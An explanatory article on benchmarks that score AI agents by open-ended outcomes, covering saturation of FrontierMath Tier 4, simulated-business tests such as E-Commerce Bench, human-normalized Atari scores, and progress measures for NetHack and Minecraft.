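# Open-ended environments that score AI agents by outcomes without a fixed maximum

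## What an outcome score without a fixed maximum is

An outcome score is a number that an evaluator reads, without an answer key, from the final state of an environment after an AI agent has acted in it. It can be the money in a simulated shop's account, the depth the agent reached in a dungeon game, or the error of a model the agent trained. If the rules state no maximum for the number, the environment is open-ended. Interest in such environments has grown partly because agents soon score near the maximum on tests that have one, and those tests then no longer distinguish stronger agents from weaker ones.

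### How a test with a fixed top wears out

An ordinary benchmark is a set of questions with a marking rule, and its score runs from 0 to 100%. A recent example is FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems assembled by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. Most of the problem writers were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent some weeks on a question in their own field and reduced the result to an answer that a computer can check. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and gets 1 point if the answer is correct and 0 if it is not.

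When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 on 11 July 2025, the best score was about 5%, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位). Across all attempts, models had solved 3 of the 50 problems, and even those solutions relied on assumptions the models had not properly justified. Epoch's page of sample problems once said that some of the problems might remain unsolved by AI for decades. Epoch's *FrontierMath Tier 4* later reported a score of 13% for GPT-5 Pro, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reported 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, OpenAI's own launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reported 97.6% for the new model.

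The 5% and 97.6% scores come from different versions of the problem set, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected 12 of the 50 problems and removed another 7. At worst, those 19 faulty problems would have limited any model to 62% on the old set, so the changes may explain some of the increase but not most of it. Two of the remaining 43 problems are public, and Epoch normally scores models on the other 41, so a score of 97.6% means 40 correct answers.

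量子位 reports that Epoch now calls the tier saturated, since Astra also solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. A test is saturated when it no longer separates the best systems because they all score near the top. By that definition, Tier 4 was not quite saturated, since OpenAI lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 87.8% and Claude Opus 5 at 73.2%, four and ten problems behind Astra. But a later model could beat Astra by only one problem, and luck could easily explain a difference that small.

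*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated only if the top models' scores are statistically alike and close to the highest level observed. Five models clustered at 20% would count as stagnation, which a better model could end. Of the 60 text benchmarks in the study, 29 showed high or very high saturation. Keeping the test questions secret made no visible difference to saturation, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so that comparison is weak.

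One response to saturation is a harder test with the same kind of score. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 math problems that nobody had solved as of August 2026. Astra scored 3% on them, and the four other AIs tested scored 0%. Another response is to use a score with no maximum. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) recommends, among other things, optimization problems such as speeding up numerical programs. There may be a human result for comparison, but the test remains useful after an AI matches it, because an even faster program would still be better.

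### Agents, runs and chance

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which presents a simulated vending-machine business, defines an agent as a computer program that lets a large language model take actions on its own to complete a task. The simplest agent is a loop in which the model calls a tool, receives the result, and calls another tool.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gives an agent ¥100,000 and a calendar year to trade on a simulated Chinese online marketplace. The agent looks for products in demand, bargains with suppliers, stocks up to four stores, sets prices, ships orders and handles returns. Nearly every tool call uses simulated time from a 600-minute working day. For example, checking the balance takes 10 minutes and opening a store takes 60. The outcome score is the agent's total assets at the end of the run. A run lasts from the first day until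 the year is over or the agent drops out.

The harness is the software around the model. It supplies the tools, memory and instructions, and it carries out the model's actions. It also manages the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). A year of trading produces far more text than fits. In E-Commerce Bench, the harness deletes the oldest exchanges once the transcript passes 120,000 tokens, with a target of freeing 60,000 each time. The agent can save up to 20 notes that are kept through these deletions. Over the year, Claude Opus 4.7 took 432 turns and lost about four windows' worth of text, while Gemini 3.5 Flash took 2,628 turns and lost nearly nineteen. With a different deletion rule, the same model might still have a record in November of which supplier cheated it in March, so the final balance depends on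 both the model and the harness.

Both the environment and the model can introduce chance into a run. The environment may generate random events, such as how many customers arrive on a given day. A seed is a number that fixes these events so that another run can face the same ones. Fan and colleagues seed their customers this way and use fixed rules to decide what price a supplier will accept. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so even with the same seed, one different email in January can change the rest of the year.

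Evaluators therefore repeat the run, often five times, and report a summary. Suppose five runs of one agent end with $0, $900, $1,000, $1,100 and $7,000. The mean is $2,000, but four of the five runs ended well below that. The median, the middle value, is $1,000. The standard deviation, which measures how far runs typically lie from the mean, is about $2,800, larger than the mean.

The uncertainty in an exam score is easier to estimate. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly, the square root of s(1 − s)/n is roughly the standard error, which is how much the score would typically shift with a different set of similar questions. Akhtar and colleagues use a version of this formula, with n reduced so that scores on very large benchmarks don't look too precise. The formula works because each question can add at most one point. A bank balance has no such limit, so one lucky month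 can add almost any amount, and the only way to learn how much is to run the agent again.

### Tasks that end and tasks that go on

Fan and colleagues divide agent tasks into episodic and continuing, a distinction from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn from rewards. An episodic task ends when the agent reaches its goal, such as fixing a reported bug and having the software's tests confirm the fix. A continuing task, such as running a business, has no natural end, and the agent accumulates a score for as long as the task goes on.

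In practice, a continuing task needs a cutoff. E-Commerce Bench stops after 365 days, so its score measures how well an agent does over that period, called the horizon. An agent that starts slowly and finishes strongly can trail a rival at day 100 but beat it at day 365.

Fan and colleagues argue that episodic tests measure only the quality of the finished product, so they don't show whether an agent recovers from failures or learns from its own history. This criticism has some merit, but a year-end balance is also a single number. A recovery in July affects the balance, but so does everything else that year, so the balance alone doesn't show the recovery. This is presumably why they also report six other measures.

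A task without a stated maximum score doesn't have to be continuing. For example, an agent that has to speed up a numerical program submits its solution and stops, so the task is episodic, but the rules specify no maximum speed.

### What arithmetic the scores allow

Scores that are amounts, such as dollars, allow the most kinds of comparison, because ratios, differences and averages are all meaningful. The ratios depend on where zero is set, however. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol ended with ¥1,431,425 on average and Qwen3.8-Max-Preview with ¥416,252, which is a ratio of 3.4. Both started with ¥100,000, and the ratio of their gains is 4.2. Both ratios are correct, so readers need to know which one is reported.

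Earning twice as much money also doesn't mean an agent is twice as skilled. Suppose a shop reinvests everything and grows by 0.35% a day. After a year it has 3.6 times its starting money. At 0.7% a day, it has 12.8 times. Doubling the daily growth rate multiplies the final balance by about three and a half, and by more over a longer run.

Milestones are defined events that mark progress through a game, such as obtaining a diamond in Minecraft, and an agent either reaches one or does not. The share of runs that reach a given milestone is a fraction that can be averaged and compared. Adding up different milestones is more doubtful because it treats them all as equally hard, when the fifth may take a hundred times as long as the fourth.

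Ranks show the order of agents but not the size of the gaps between them. The agent in first place may have scored slightly higher than the one in second, or three times as high. A rank also depends on who else took part, so an agent can drop from third to tenth without doing anything differently. Unlike the other scores, ranks have a maximum, which is first place, but the performance needed to reach it has no stated limit and rises as the field improves.

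The last kind of score measures improvement over a starting solution. If a program took 10 seconds and now takes 5, the speed-up is 2, and cutting the time to 2.5 seconds would make it 4. These scores can be compared as ratios as long as every agent began from the same program, since a badly written program is easy to improve by a large factor. An agent that makes one program twice as fast and another half as fast has gained nothing overall in proportional terms, but the arithmetic mean of 2 and 0.5 is 1.25. The geometric mean, which is the square root of their product, correctly gives 1.

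### No stated maximum is not the same as no maximum

Suppose a simulated shop has 12 slots, each for one product. Customers buy at most 5 units of each product a day, nobody pays more than $1 above cost, and the run lasts 365 days. The agent knows the number of slots and days but nothing about the customers, and its instructions don't include a maximum score. The shop's profit still cannot exceed 12 × 5 × $1 = $60 a day, or $21,900 over the year.

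The same reasoning applies to any run that has a last step and a limit on how much the agent can gain in one step. If the agent starts with S dollars, gains at most G per step and has T steps, it cannot finish with more than S + T × G, even if nobody knows the value of G.

This figure is an upper bound on the true maximum, which may well be lower. If the toy shop opens empty and the first delivery takes three days, the best possible profit is 362 × $60 = $21,720. That profit assumes a player who knows from the start what customers want and what they will pay. A player who has to find out by trying will sell some toys too cheaply and fail to sell others, so the best profit anyone could reliably expect is even lower.

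Both conditions matter. A shop that never closed would have no maximum total, even at $60 a day, though its earnings per day would still have a maximum. If the limit on a day's gain grows with the agent's money, the maximum can be finite but too large to be useful. For example, $500 growing at 10% a day for 365 days comes to more than 600 quadrillion dollars. Most simulated shops would run out of customers long before reaching such a total. E-Commerce Bench allows four stores and uses a fixed model of demand, so it also has a best possible year, as long as buyers give up at some price. A speed-up has a limit too, since no program runs in zero time, but usually nobody can say how fast the fastest program would be.

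Headroom is the difference between the best score so far and the best score the rules permit. On an exam with a correct answer key, it is 100% minus the best score so far. In an open-ended environment, someone has to estimate it, as the company behind Vending-Bench did for the benchmark's sequel, which Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes.

### Three claims for such scores

The case for open-ended environments rests on three claims, and they can fail separately.

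Fan and colleagues write that, when customers' and suppliers' decisions are held fixed, a difference in outcome comes entirely from the agent's policy, its way of choosing actions, and not from chance. Fixing those decisions removes chance from the market, but the model's own choices can still vary randomly between runs. Four of their 18 models went bankrupt in some of their five runs but not in others. Whether five runs are enough to rank two agents depends on how much each agent's results vary.

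An outcome score without a fixed maximum can still leave an agent little room to improve. In the toy shop, an agent that made $21,000 would have almost nothing left to gain, but readers couldn't tell this from a leaderboard that listed no maximum. Epoch AI makes a careful version of the claim that such scores leave plenty of room when it says that a human baseline need not be the end of an optimization test. That is surely correct, but it doesn't establish how far above the baseline scores can go.

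Finally, a high score is supposed to show a general ability. Backlund and Petersson present their vending machine as a test of long-term coherence, the ability to keep a goal, a correct picture of the situation and a consistent plan over a long run, rather than of skill at selling. Yet GPT-5.6 Sol, the highest earner in E-Commerce Bench, came 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. An agent can evidently make the most money while being poor at something a good merchant should do well. It is unclear how much of its lead would carry over to a different business, or to tasks outside business.

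## Human-normalized scores on Atari games

Games for the Atari 2600, a home video-game console released in 1977, provided the first open-ended scores that many researchers used in common. The games count points, usually with no stated limit. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced software that lets a program play these games in an emulator. The program takes the screen image as input, chooses one of 18 joystick actions, and receives the points it has just gained as its reward.

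They chose Atari games partly because other people had designed them for human players, so no researcher could have shaped the tasks to suit a favourite method. They tuned their own methods on five games, then tested them on 50 others drawn at random from a longer list. Each method still trained on each of those games before it received a score. Generality here therefore means that one learning method, with the same settings, can learn many games, not that a program trained on one game can play another. In most of the work below, an "agent" is a method that researchers train afresh for every game.

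### Putting every game on one scale

Averaging raw points across games isn't useful because games score on very different scales. In Pong, the score is the points won minus the points lost, from −21 to 21. In Seaquest, a submarine game, the usual human reference is about 42,000 points. An agent that went from losing every rally in Pong to winning every one would add only 42 points to its total across games, while improving at Seaquest could add tens of thousands.

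The human-normalized score rescales each game so that random play is 0 and a chosen human reference is 1, or 100%:

normalized score = (agent − random) / (human − random)

The standard scores for random and human play come from the 2015 paper on DQN, a game-playing agent from the AI company DeepMind. Researchers still use them, for example in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (2026).

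*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) reports scores for MuZero, a later DeepMind agent. In Seaquest, random play scores 68.40, the human scored 42,054.71, and MuZero scores 999,976.52, so MuZero's normalized score is 999,908.12 / 41,986.31, or about 23.8 (2,380%). In Double Dunk, a basketball game scored by the difference between the two sides, random play loses by 18.55 points, the human lost by 16.40, and MuZero wins by 23.94. Its normalized score is 42.49 / 2.15, or about 19.8 (1,980%). The formula is meant to make scores comparable across games, and here it converts gains over random play of about a million points and about 42 points into similar numbers.

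However, the denominator for Double Dunk is very small. The human scored only 2.15 points more than random play, so each further point adds 47 percentage points to an agent's score. If the human had lost by 10 instead, MuZero's score would be about 500%. In Time Pilot, a shooting game, the human beat random play by only 1,661 points, so MuZero's 476,764 points give a normalized score of 28,487%. In Pong, MuZero won 21–0, the best possible result, but scored only 118% because the human was already winning comfortably. The maximum normalized score therefore depends on how well the human played and how many points the game allows, and the agent's own play determines how much of that it reaches.

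An agent's human-normalized score can depend heavily on the human reference score. Schrittwieser and colleagues tested MuZero on Ms. Pac-Man with two ways of starting the game, each with its own human reference. MuZero scored 243,401 points with one and 230,650 with the other, a difference of about 5%. But the human references were 6,952 and 15,375 points, so MuZero's normalized scores were 3,659% and 1,518%.

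### From DQN to Agent57

DQN used a neural network to estimate, from the pixels on the screen, how many future points each action would bring. In *Rainbow* (2017), Hessel, Modayil and colleagues combined six published improvements to DQN in an agent of the same name. They report a median human-normalized score of 223% across 57 games, against 79% for DQN. According to *Fast and Data-Efficient Training of Rainbow* (2021), DQN scored above the human reference on 24 of 53 games and Rainbow on 40.

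MuZero learns to predict the rewards that follow from its actions and uses those predictions to plan ahead. Its median human-normalized score was 2,041% and its mean was 4,999%, but it scored below the human reference on six games: Montezuma's Revenge, Pitfall!, Private Eye, Skiing, Solaris and Venture. Its highest score on these games was 22%, and on Skiing and Solaris it did worse than random play.

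Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020) explain in *Agent57* why such games are hard. In Montezuma's Revenge and Venture, a player may need hundreds of actions to earn the first point, so an agent that learns only from points has nothing to learn from. In Skiing, each missed gate adds a five-second penalty, but the agent receives its whole reward at the end of the run and has to work out which early mistakes reduced it. Agent57 receives an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations. A separate controller adjusts how much the agent explores and how much weight it gives to distant rewards in each game.

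With these changes, Agent57 became the first agent to pass the human reference on all 57 games. It passed the reference on 51 games within 5 billion frames, but Skiing took 78 billion, or about 41 years of continuous play at the console's 60 frames a second.

| Agent | Year | Median | Mean | Capped mean | Games above the human reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 2015 | 79% | – | – | 24 of 53 |
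| Rainbow | 2017 | 223% | – | – | 40 of 53 |
| MuZero | 2019 | 2,041% | 4,999% | 89.9% | 51 of 57 |
| Agent57 | 2020 | 1,933% | 4,766% | 100% | 57 of 57 |

(Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues give MuZero a higher mean and median, 5,662% and 2,382%, but the game-by-game scores in MuZero's own paper reproduce the figures in the table.)

On the mean and the median, MuZero is the better agent. On the capped mean and the number of games passed, Agent57 is.

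### Why researchers moved from the mean to the median to the capped mean

Five games (Time Pilot, Assault, Krull, Chopper Command and James Bond) account for 39% of MuZero's mean score. If MuZero improved to exactly 100% on all six games where it scored below 100%, its mean would rise from 4,999% to 5,011%. A 2.4% improvement at Time Pilot alone would have the same effect, so someone trying to raise the mean has little reason to work on Montezuma's Revenge.

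Researchers knew about this problem from the start. Bellemare and colleagues found that one of their five learning methods had a much higher average than the rest entirely because of a single game, Zaxxon. Hessel and colleagues preferred the median for the same reason and named Atlantis as one of the games that dominate the mean. The effect persists in *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025), where a version of DQN has about twice the mean score of PPO, another standard learning method (949% against 447%), but nearly the same median (177% against 173%).

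The median is the score on the middle game, which for MuZero is River Raid. Extreme scores on other games don't raise it, but few other changes affect it either. The imagined improvement on six failed games would leave MuZero's median at 2,041%, because those games would still be in the lower half. In principle, an agent could fail completely at 28 of the 57 games and still have a median in the thousands.

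Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues therefore also report a capped mean, which counts scores above 100% as 100% and negative scores as 0 before averaging. After capping, MuZero has 100% on 51 games, 22.0% on Private Eye, 3.4% on Pitfall! and almost 0% on the other four, so its capped mean is 5,125.4 / 57, or 89.9%. The shortfall comes entirely from the six games below 100%. But capping discards all differences above 100%, so an agent that scores 101% on every game gets the same result as one that scores 10,000%.

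The capped mean also has a maximum of 100%, even though the underlying scores nominally had none. Agent57 reached it, so no later agent could do better by that measure. Scores in some individual games had also reached their limits. The best possible result in Pong is 21–0, and the best possible run in Skiing scores only 108% on the normalized scale.

Percentiles keep more of the information. At the 5th percentile of games, near the bottom of each agent's results, Agent57 scored 117% and MuZero 0.03%. Many later papers use the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results, which is steadier than the median but also leaves out the weakest games. No one summary is correct for every purpose. The capped mean is the most relevant for finding a method that never fails badly, and I expect most people who call an agent "general" mean something like that.

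### Which human the agents beat

Papers describe the same human reference very differently. Hessel and colleagues refer to a human expert, and *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* refers to "professional-human" scores. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a person who had played each game for two hours. Toromanoff, Wirbel and Moutarde (2019), in *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?*, call the reference a beginner. These descriptions are compatible if the person tested games for a living but had little practice at these particular games.

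Toromanoff and his co-authors looked up the human world records for 58 Atari games and converted them to human-normalized scores. The median record was about 4,400% and the mean about 99,300%, compared with roughly 200% and 800% for Rainbow. They then changed the scale so that random play scored 0% and the human world record scored 100%. On this scale, Rainbow's published results had a median of 4.2%, and it beat the record on two games.

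A weaker human reference would have made the agents' normalized scores even higher. In the original experiments of Bellemare and colleagues, a person who had never played an Atari 2600 game averaged 156 points at Seaquest in games of at most five minutes. The best learning method in those experiments scored 665, which gives a human-normalized score of about 1,160% against that beginner and 1.4% against the later reference of 42,055.

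Time limits also affect the comparison. Most papers stop a game after 30 minutes, but *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) used 5 minutes, and record holders often played for hours. In an easy game such as Atlantis, a good agent never dies, so a limit six times as long gives a score about six times as high. The limit also creates an unstated maximum score. In 30 minutes of Atlantis, MuZero scored 1,674,767 and R2D2, an earlier DeepMind agent, scored 1,620,764. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that small differences between agents that all survive to the limit are weak evidence about their methods.

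Rainbow was retested under stricter rules, which included randomly repeating some of its actions so that it could not rely on a memorized sequence. Its median score relative to the human records was 2.35% with a 5-minute limit, 2.61% with 30 minutes and 2.83% with no limit, and it beat zero, one and three records respectively. Longer play helped a great deal on a few games but hardly at all on the typical one, so the time limit explains little of the gap to the record holders.

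The record is also a harsh standard because it is the best single game by any of many devoted players, whereas an agent's score is an average over many games. The gap would presumably be smaller if researchers compared agents' averages with the record holders' averages, but nobody has collected their ordinary scores.

Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues accept that the usual human reference may underestimate what people can do, but they defend it as a measure of "reasonable performance" across the 57 games. This fits the environment's original purpose, which was to test general competency rather than mastery. Their agent was the first to outscore an ordinary player on every game, which was a real achievement. But that result doesn't justify the word "superhuman", which many papers had attached to the same scores.

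*A Review for Deep Reinforcement Learning in Atari* (2021) sets the stricter condition that a superhuman agent should learn faster than people as well as reach a higher final score. Agent57 fails this condition because its training on the game Skiing took 41 years of game time.

Later agents scored far higher than Rainbow. One of them, LBC, has a mean human-normalized score above 10,000%, according to *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence*, but a large gap to the world records remains. A few games can also dominate the mean on the record scale, so *GDI* (2021) caps each game's score at 200% of the record, as Toromanoff and his co-authors had recommended.

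### Atari with less practice, and with language models

The amount of training can change a score more than the choice of method. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports that Agent57 averaged 3,094 points on Alien after 1 billion frames, less than half the human reference of 7,128, and 252,890 after 90 billion. A newer agent, MEME, reached 41,049 after 200 million frames. A normalized score is therefore hard to interpret without the number of training frames.

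Much recent work sets that budget very low. The Atari 100k benchmark, which Kaiser and colleagues proposed in 2020, allows an agent 100,000 actions on each of 26 games. Each action lasts four frames, so this comes to 1.85 hours of play, as *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* (2025) explains, or about as long as a person would need to become reasonably good. The games and the scoring formula are the same as before, but with so little play, agents again score below the human reference on many games. In *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), the strongest agent averages 1,204.5 points on Alien, which is about 15% on the normalized scale.

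Agents again have room to improve, and mean scores can again mislead. *NASDAQ* (2026) compares five agents on the 26 games. DreamerV3, which learns a model of each game and practises inside it, has a mean of 125% and a median of 49%. Its mean is above human level even though it fell far short of that level on at least half the games. The paper's new method, also called NASDAQ, has a higher mean than an older method called SPR (93% to 65%) but a lower median (34% to 42%). Which is the better learner depends on whether a researcher cares more about large successes or about the typical game.

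Other researchers limit computing power rather than how much the agent practices. Rainbow originally needed about ten days to train on 200 million frames of one game. In *Beyond The Rainbow*, Clark, Towers and colleagues (2024) trained an improved version on the same number of frames within 12 hours on a high-end desktop PC, and it reached an interquartile mean of 740% over 60 games. The aim of this work is a good score with limited computing power, so it matters little that Agent57 passed the human reference years ago.

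Researchers also use Atari games to test vision-language models, which take in images as well as text. *AtariBench* (2026) tests these models on 20 games and, on 16 of them, compares the models with conventional agents trained separately for each game. The conventional agents came first on 14 games, second on one and third on one, for an average rank of 1.19. The paper also gives the raw points for each game.

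General-purpose language models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, still scored lower than small specialised programs on most of these games, though by 2020 agents had already beaten the benchmark's best-known human reference scores on every game. This result doesn't show that the older agents are more capable overall, because each had practised one game at length and could do nothing else.

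## Progress through long games: NetHack, Minecraft and Factorio

Most Atari games award points within seconds or minutes, so researchers can soon compare even weak agents by score. Some other games are so long that agents almost never finish them, and the in-game points, if any, don't show how close an agent came to finishing. Researchers then have to decide what counts as progress. They have used in-game points and the depth an agent reaches for NetHack, the items it obtains for Minecraft, and the value of what its factory produces for Factorio.

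### NetHack and its first competition

NetHack is a dungeon game from 1987 that draws its map in text characters. According to *MiniHack the Planet* (2021), the player descends through more than 50 randomly generated levels, retrieves an amulet from the bottom, carries it back up, and then must get through five difficult final levels. Players call a win an ascension. A character who dies stays dead, and the next game starts in a new dungeon. People often take years to win for the first time, even when they use the NetHack Wiki.

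Küttler, Nardelli and colleagues (2020), in *The NetHack Learning Environment*, turned NetHack into a research environment. They wanted a game hard enough to occupy researchers for a long time but light enough on computing power to run in large numbers, and NetHack's text display makes it very fast. Their own agent learned by trial and error, with an extra reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, and succeeded only in the early stages of the game. One difficulty is that a NetHack game has 10 to 100 times as many steps as a game of StarCraft II, a strategy game that AI researchers had used before, according to *Dungeons and Data* (2022).

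The machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted a NetHack competition in 2021. Participants could train an agent or write a symbolic bot, a program that follows fixed rules. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022) reports that the symbolic bots beat the trained agents by a large margin and that no entry came close to winning the game. According to *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (2023), the median in-game score of the best symbolic bots was more than four times that of the best neural networks.

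A bot's author can write rules such as "eat when starving" and "retreat when badly wounded" directly into the program. A learning agent has to discover them through many deaths, which often come long after the mistake that caused them. Researchers later trained neural networks to imitate recorded games played by AutoAscend, the bot that won the competition. Three years after the competition, the best NetHack agent was still a hand-written program.

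### Why NetHack's points are a poor guide to winning

NetHack awards points for killing monsters, collecting gold, identifying objects and going deeper, among other things. In the game's code, each new dungeon level is worth 50 points, plus another 1,000 for each level from the 21st to the 30th. An agent therefore gains only 200 points for descending from level 1 to level 5. It can earn far more by staying near the top and killing the monsters it meets, though this brings it no closer to the amulet.

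Winning doesn't correct this, since it at most doubles the points a player already has. Winning scores range from a few hundred thousand points to several million, according to *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that tests language models on six games. A player who wins quickly can score a tenth as much as one who wins slowly, and less than one who collected points for weeks and then died.

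*diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023), however, uses the game score to compare agents and calls it "a measure of meaningful progress". This is reasonable for weak agents, because at first surviving longer and killing more monsters improve both the score and the chance of winning. The two stop rising together once an agent is good at surviving, or once its designers train it on the score itself. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) trains its agent this way, with each step's reward equal to the change in score. It therefore also reports Paglieri and colleagues' measure, which it treats as the better guide to progress.

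### How BALROG turns human games into a progress score

BALROG's measure uses two numbers that NetHack already tracks. The dungeon level is how deep the character has gone, and the experience level, from 1 to 30, is how strong the character has become. Paglieri and colleagues took a large collection of games that people had played online and recorded the dungeon and experience levels reached in each game and whether the player won. They then calculated how often players who reached each level went on to win.

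Suppose the collection included 100 wins, and players reached dungeon level 10 in 2,000 games, including all 100 wins. Reaching that level would then score 100 / 2,000, or 5%. If players reached experience level 6 in 4,000 games, again including all the wins, reaching it would score 2.5%. An agent that reached both levels would receive the higher score, 5%. The starting levels score 0% and an ascension scores 100%. The benchmark averages the score over several runs, five by default for NetHack.

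This measure has a major advantage over points because it has been checked against wins. Killing a thousand weak monsters raises the score only if it raises the experience level. The first few levels add almost nothing to it, which is fair because most people who reach them still lose.

However, the percentage measures how often people went on to win, which can differ from the agent's chance of winning. In the invented example, 5% of the people who reached dungeon level 10 won, because most of them had built up a strong character on the way down. An agent can reach the same level by running for the stairs with a character that will die in its next fight. Both score at least 5%, because the measure uses only the better of the two levels. An agent that averages 5% may therefore have almost no chance of winning, rather than one in 20.

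Depth is also an imperfect measure of a good player's progress. As *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* notes, players go back to earlier levels and explore side branches such as the Gnomish Mines. An agent that did this to prepare for later levels would gain nothing on the dungeon scale in the meantime.

### NetHack scores from 2024 to 2026

In BALROG's first results, from November 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview had the highest NetHack score, 1.57%. Seven of the 13 models scored exactly 0. BALROG's *NetHack Learning Environment* page lists GPT-4o at 0.37%, with a standard error of 0.37. With five runs, the standard error equals the average when four runs score 0 and one does not, so GPT-4o apparently made measurable progress in only one run, which scored about 1.85%. At scores this low, a model's rank could depend on whether it happened to find a staircase in one run.

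Scores had risen by 2026 but were still low. *AutoMem* (Wu, Zhu et al., 2026) lists the leaderboard's results for several newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored 6.8% (standard error 3.2), Gemini 3.1 Pro 2.6%, and Claude Opus 4.5 2.0%. Gemini is unlikely to have become much worse at NetHack between versions, and one unusually good game may explain most of Gemini 3 Pro's lead. For example, four runs at 3.6% and one at 19.6% would produce exactly its reported average and standard error.

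Wu and colleagues also changed how a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-32B, kept notes. A stronger model read records of its games, found where its notes had failed, and rewrote the software that managed them. In one case, the agent's map file had filled with thousands of duplicate coordinates, which made the useful entries hard to find. With the model unchanged, these revisions raised its NetHack score from 0.42% to 1.57%, and training a copy of the model to handle the notes raised it to 1.85%. Claude Opus 4.5 gets about the same score with BALROG's standard harness, which gives a model only its 16 most recent observations. A low leaderboard score may therefore result mostly from having too few observations for a game of tens of thousands of turns.

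A much better result came from outside the benchmark. Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won the game on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 turns, on its third attempt. He believes this is the first recorded win by a language-model agent, and he published the game server's record of the win. Astra wrote its own harness, which kept its memory in files, let it send several actions at once, and used small helper programs for tedious work. It could also consult the game's source code. The winning run would count as 100% on BALROG's scale, but comparing it with 6.8% isn't fair because the other models had none of this help.

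Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, describe this win and the earlier ones by bots as narrow escapes that needed lucky dungeons and an easy character (Astra played a Valkyrie, a common choice for beginners). Their company, Antithesis, sells software that searches for bugs by trying enormous numbers of inputs. They say it can find a winning sequence of moves within five minutes for nearly 80% of NetHack seeds, though they have a commercial interest in the claim. Searching a known seed is also a different task from playing, because a search can try many continuations and keep the one that works, whereas Astra could not undo its mistakes.

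### Minecraft's technology tree

Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building in a world made of blocks, has no main score or required goal. Researchers instead measure how far an agent gets through the game's technology tree, the order in which tools and materials unlock others.

A new Minecraft player punches a tree to get logs and turns the logs into planks. The planks make sticks and a crafting table, which the player uses to make a wooden pickaxe. The wooden pickaxe can mine stone, which makes a stone pickaxe and a furnace. The stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, the furnace smelts the ore into ingots, and three ingots and two sticks make an iron pickaxe. Only an iron pickaxe or a better one can mine diamonds, which lie deep underground. Three diamonds and two sticks make a diamond pickaxe, which can mine obsidian, the material for a portal to a second world called the Nether.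 Materials from the Nether help the player find a third world, the End, and the dragon there that most people treat as the game's final opponent.

Each step depends on the ones before it, so small failure rates compound. An agent that succeeds at each of ten steps 80% of the time completes all ten in about 11% of its attempts (0.8¹⁰). At 90% per step, it completes all ten in about 35%.

In 2019 Guss and colleagues released MineRL, a collection of more than 60 million recorded steps of people playing Minecraft, and organized a competition to build agents that could obtain a diamond. Agents earned points for 12 items, from 1 for a log to 256 for an iron pickaxe and 1,024 for a diamond. An agent that obtained everything except the diamond would have 547 points, about a third of the total. No team obtained a diamond, so the scores mostly reflected how far each agent got towards one. In 2022 Fan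 and colleagues released MineDojo, a Minecraft environment with thousands of tasks and a library of online videos, wiki pages and forum posts about the game.

### Four ways to score progress in Minecraft

The simplest measure is the furthest milestone an agent ever reached, but one success in 10,000 attempts then counts as much as success in every attempt. The measure also rises with the number of attempts, which favors laboratories that can run more of them.

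A success rate for each milestone shows how reliably an agent reaches it, but with several rates per agent, it may be unclear which of two agents is better. One agent may nearly always make an iron pickaxe but never find a diamond, while another occasionally finds diamonds but often dies before it has any iron.

Wang and colleagues (2023) evaluated Voyager, an agent that used GPT-4 to explore Minecraft, by a third measure, the number of different items it found. This measure includes items outside the main progression that a list of milestones leaves out, but it counts every item equally. Minecraft has 16 colours of wool, so an agent that collected wool in many colours could add more to its count than one that advanced from a wooden pickaxe to a diamond one.

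The fourth measure comes from Crafter, a simplified two-dimensional game modelled on Minecraft, which Hafner introduced in 2021. Crafter has 22 achievements, such as collecting wood, defeating a zombie and finding a diamond. If sᵢ is the percentage of games in which the agent unlocks achievement i, then its score is:

score = exp(mean of ln(1 + sᵢ)) − 1

This is a geometric mean, with 1 added to each percentage so that a single achievement at 0% doesn't reduce the whole score to 0.

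Suppose the game had only four achievements, two easy and two hard. Agent A unlocks both easy ones in every game and never unlocks a hard one, so its percentages are 100, 100, 0 and 0. Agent B unlocks each easy one in 70% of games and each hard one in 10%. Agent A has the higher ordinary average, 50% against 40%. Under Crafter's formula, A scores (101 × 101 × 1 × 1)^(1/4) − 1, or 9.0%, and B scores (71 × 71 × 11 × 11)^(1/4) − 1, or 26.9%. B scores about three times as high as A because it sometimes unlocks the hard achievements.

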